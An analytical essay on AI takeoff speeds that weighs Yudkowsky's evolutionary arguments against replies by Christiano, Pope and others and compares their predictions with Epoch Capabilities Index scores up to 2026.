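| Value of p | Returns on effort | How ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Diminishing | In a straight line |
| 1 | Constant | Exponentially |
| 2 | Increasing | Without limit as a particular date approaches |

In these terms, Yudkowsky thinks the fossils support a p of 1 or somewhat more. Physical limits would stop any real system before it became infinitely capable. The fossils also don't show how quickly AI would improve, which is the larger problem for a forecaster. With constant returns, ability could double every day or every decade, depending on how much research an AI of a given ability can do.

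Yudkowsky supports his reading of the fossils with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brings little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and divert the saved energy elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. But easier access to food could also explain the growth. Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking allowed human ancestors to feed so many neurons, and a larger energy supply can support a larger brain even while the benefit of each extra neuron is falling.

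He also uses a standard result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about

2 × ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With a 3 percent advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations, or about 17,500 years. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the spread would take 17.5 million years, longer than the human line has existed. Yudkowsky infers that useful mutations can't have become nearly worthless as brains improved.

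This inference is sound for a single mutation spreading alone. But brain size depends on many genetic variants, and Hledík, Barton and Tkačik showed that selection can act weakly on thousands of sites at once. Yudkowsky himself notes that a small cognitive gain can produce a large gain in fitness. For example, if people competed for mates who seemed slightly cleverer, a tiny improvement in thinking could have brought many more children.

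### What the comparison leaves unmeasured

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Growth in brain size | Three- to fourfold |
| Time available | Six to ten million years, or a few hundred thousand generations |
| Ability of one human relative to one chimpanzee | No common scale |
| Improvement in the brain's algorithms | Inferred from behaviour |
| Share of selection that acted on brains | Unknown, but it probably rose |
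| Share of human achievement due to culture | Disputed |

Returns are the gain in ability divided by the effort that produced it, and nobody has measured either quantity. Brain volume serves as a proxy for ability, and time as a proxy for effort. Time is a good proxy only if selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant, and Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly increased. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their success in competition would have depended on having a better one.

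In the figures above, brain growth was about 2.2 times as fast in the second stage as in the first. If selection on brains became more than 2.2 times as strong, each unit of selection added less volume than before, so returns were diminishing. Yudkowsky replies that there is little room for this, partly because some mutations are useful only after others have spread, which limits how much stronger selection can speed up evolution. But this limit is itself a diminishing return on selection. The fossils are evidence against extreme claims, such as that each small gain in intelligence requires ten times as much hardware as the last, but they can't show whether returns were constant or falling moderately.

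Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to forecast AI progress. He would be astonished if it took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level, because evolution took about 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus* and then produced humans within another 1.8 million. In the same proportion, if the first stage of engineering took eighty years, the second would take about three months.

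Like Moravec's timetable, that conversion fails because machines don't have to pass through the same stages as evolution did. Yudkowsky allowed for this, suggesting that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most problems by a route that doesn't lead to human-level intelligence.

### Christiano's reply about selection pressure

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that chimpanzee evolution was hardly selecting for technological ability. Chimpanzees survive by finding fruit, avoiding leopards and getting on with other chimpanzees, and a talent for science would not help them have more offspring. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Natural selection can't favour a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even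 when their group gains a great deal.

AI developers are constantly trying to make their systems more useful. Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as these become available, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. A car maker might halve fuel consumption within a few years of first trying if it had spent decades working only on engine power, but not if it had always worked on fuel consumption, because it would already have made the easy gains. On this view, the human jump occurred because selection changed direction, so it is weak evidence about intelligence itself.

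The forum post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two assumptions in this reply. It gives a 50 percent probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. It gives 30 percent to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. These are rough personal judgements, and the second figure is not the probability of a gradual takeoff, because pursuing "every" such improvement is a demanding standard.

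On the first assumption, the post cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one animal to another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) copies. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average from 10 copies to 20, and raising p to 99 percent increases it to 100. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more valuable, even if selection never changed direction. An AI system under constant pressure to be useful could also improve suddenly when its supporting skills reached a certain level.

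*Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in *Perceptrons*. Researchers also understand little of what happens inside a trained network, so they could easily miss an important idea. The longer an idea that makes better use of computation goes unnoticed while computers improve, the larger the jump when somebody finds it. Christiano's best evidence against this is that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even though people must have overlooked good ideas in those fields too.

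Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that ability should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it, but he thought human evolution was still evidence about which designs are possible. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting other people produced a brain that could later design a nuclear power station. This took a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape, so he argued that small changes to some designs must improve performance in many fields at once.

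That is good evidence that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will find one suddenly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that gradient descent takes a somewhat smoother path, since it lets models learn many shallow patterns from very large datasets. Christiano's explanation for the human jump is plausible enough that the jump isn't strong evidence for a fast takeoff, but the explanation gives no independent reason to expect a slow one. *Takeoff speeds* bases that expectation on the general observation that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

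### Whether culture was a one-time gain

Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture, which he thinks accumulates information far faster than genes do. He argues that individual brains became steadily more capable as they grew larger and more efficient, but that this had little effect while almost everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on enough of their knowledge, the results of billions of learning steps per lifetime began to build up across generations.

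AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so Pope thinks AI has no similar store of unused learning to draw on. He cites experiments in which an outer training program searches for a network that learns new tasks quickly, while an inner program does the learning. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner program as in the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner program's computation and got about the same performance. Pope therefore sees no sign that developers would gain from dividing their effort as evolution did.

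Vinding (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calling the technological gap between chimpanzees and modern humans "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", since a species can begin to build on its own discoveries only once.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in 2013. He accepted that humans had crossed such a threshold, but doubted that such a young species was already 99 percent of the way across it. People still pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the example of a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The crowd would presumably have done better if it could have copied its best players' skills to everyone else. Yudkowsky later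 learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

The printing press is better evidence for Yudkowsky. It improved the transmission of knowledge long after speech and writing began, and the Industrial Revolution followed. So going from no culture to some culture may not have been the only large gain available. But computers excel at copying, which supports Pope's view that AI has already made much of this gain.

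AI systems may still be able to gain something, as humans did, from sharing and building on what individuals learn. Many copies of a model work for different people every day, and most of what a copy works out during a task is lost when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, unless software saves it as text or developers use it in later training. Reliable ways to combine those lessons could speed up progress, but the gain would probably be much smaller than it was for humans, because developers already train models on records of earlier work.

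Another reply to Pope, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes his account of what started the human jump. Human children absorb far more knowledge from others than young chimpanzees do, but this doesn't prove that this ability started the jump. It could have evolved later, in response to existing culture. The reply draws a comparison with dogs. Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but nobody would explain their origin by latent loyalty in their ancestors. If the cause of the human jump is uncertain, Pope's claim that AI development lacks that cause is uncertain too.

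Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He writes that one could happen if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves AI, or if they collected their own training data much faster than people collect it for them. He expects either to cause a smaller relative jump than human culture did. These possibilities depend on how AI research works, so the chimpanzee comparison can't be used to estimate their speed.

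### Jumps in ability and jumps in economic effect

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing ability with its effects. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, but farming is only about 10,000 years old and industry less than 300. The accelerations Hanson found in economic growth therefore happened without comparable growth in brain size. They would not have shown up in measurements of individual ability, and anyone judging intelligence by output alone would have wrongly concluded that it had jumped.

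A gradual improvement in AI's abilities could have a sudden effect. Suppose the share of trips that a driverless car can complete unaided rises slowly from 90 to 100 percent. The owner has to pay a driver until near the end of that period and then can stop. A sudden improvement could also take effect slowly, for example if a laboratory invents a system that can design a vaccine in an hour but clinical trials still take a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that people can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so its economic value may rise smoothly even if its abilities don't. A wild animal has no such help and must do everything well enough to survive.

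Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would mean much faster growth than the world economy has ever experienced.

In his published debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected no such warning. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep economic output near its trend until an AI became powerful enough to bypass them, after which events would move too fast for economic statistics to track. He rejected the assumption that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology must have at least 10 percent of the effect. His counterexample was chimpanzees, which share most of our brain design but have made no progress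 toward building spacecraft.

### Testing the predictions against the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is one of the few long-running measures of general AI ability. It combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Its statistical method estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. On any one test, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. If ten points triple the odds, a model that solves half the problems would solve 75 percent with ten more points and 90 percent with twenty more.

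| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. At those rates, the best score should have reached 165 or 166 in the 13 months after GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is less than two months ahead of the trend. Epoch's tables differ slightly between editions, so a gap this small means little.

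This record fits Christiano's and Pope's views better than the prediction that ability must leap as soon as models approach the human level. Models overtook people on many of these tests between 2023 and 2026, and the index rose without a sudden jump. Its growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, but both views allow for a change in slope. However, neither Christiano nor Pope predicted growth of 14 or 15 points a year, so the record supports only the general idea of gradual progress.

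The record is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. In 2013 he predicted that a system that can improve itself will either get stuck without outside help or break through into very rapid growth, with few cases in between. Until a system breaks through, progress depends mostly on human researchers and can be steady. The evidence against his theory would be stronger if AI systems took over most AI research and the index still rose at 15 points a year. That would suggest that improvements were getting harder to make about as fast as the systems were getting better at research. AI companies say their models already do a growing share of this work, but people still direct most of it.

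A steadily rising index also can't rule out a later jump in economic effect, because it doesn't measure effects. If Pope is right about human ancestors, a similar index of their individual abilities would have risen smoothly up to the point when culture took off. The index also doesn't settle Christiano's prediction about world output, since neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling has happened.

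The index could also miss or understate a jump in ability. Once the best models solve nearly every problem on the tests, a much better model can score only slightly higher until somebody writes harder tests. Epoch can score only the models it has access to, and companies use new models internally before releasing them. A takeoff that lasted only a few weeks could be over before it appeared in the index.
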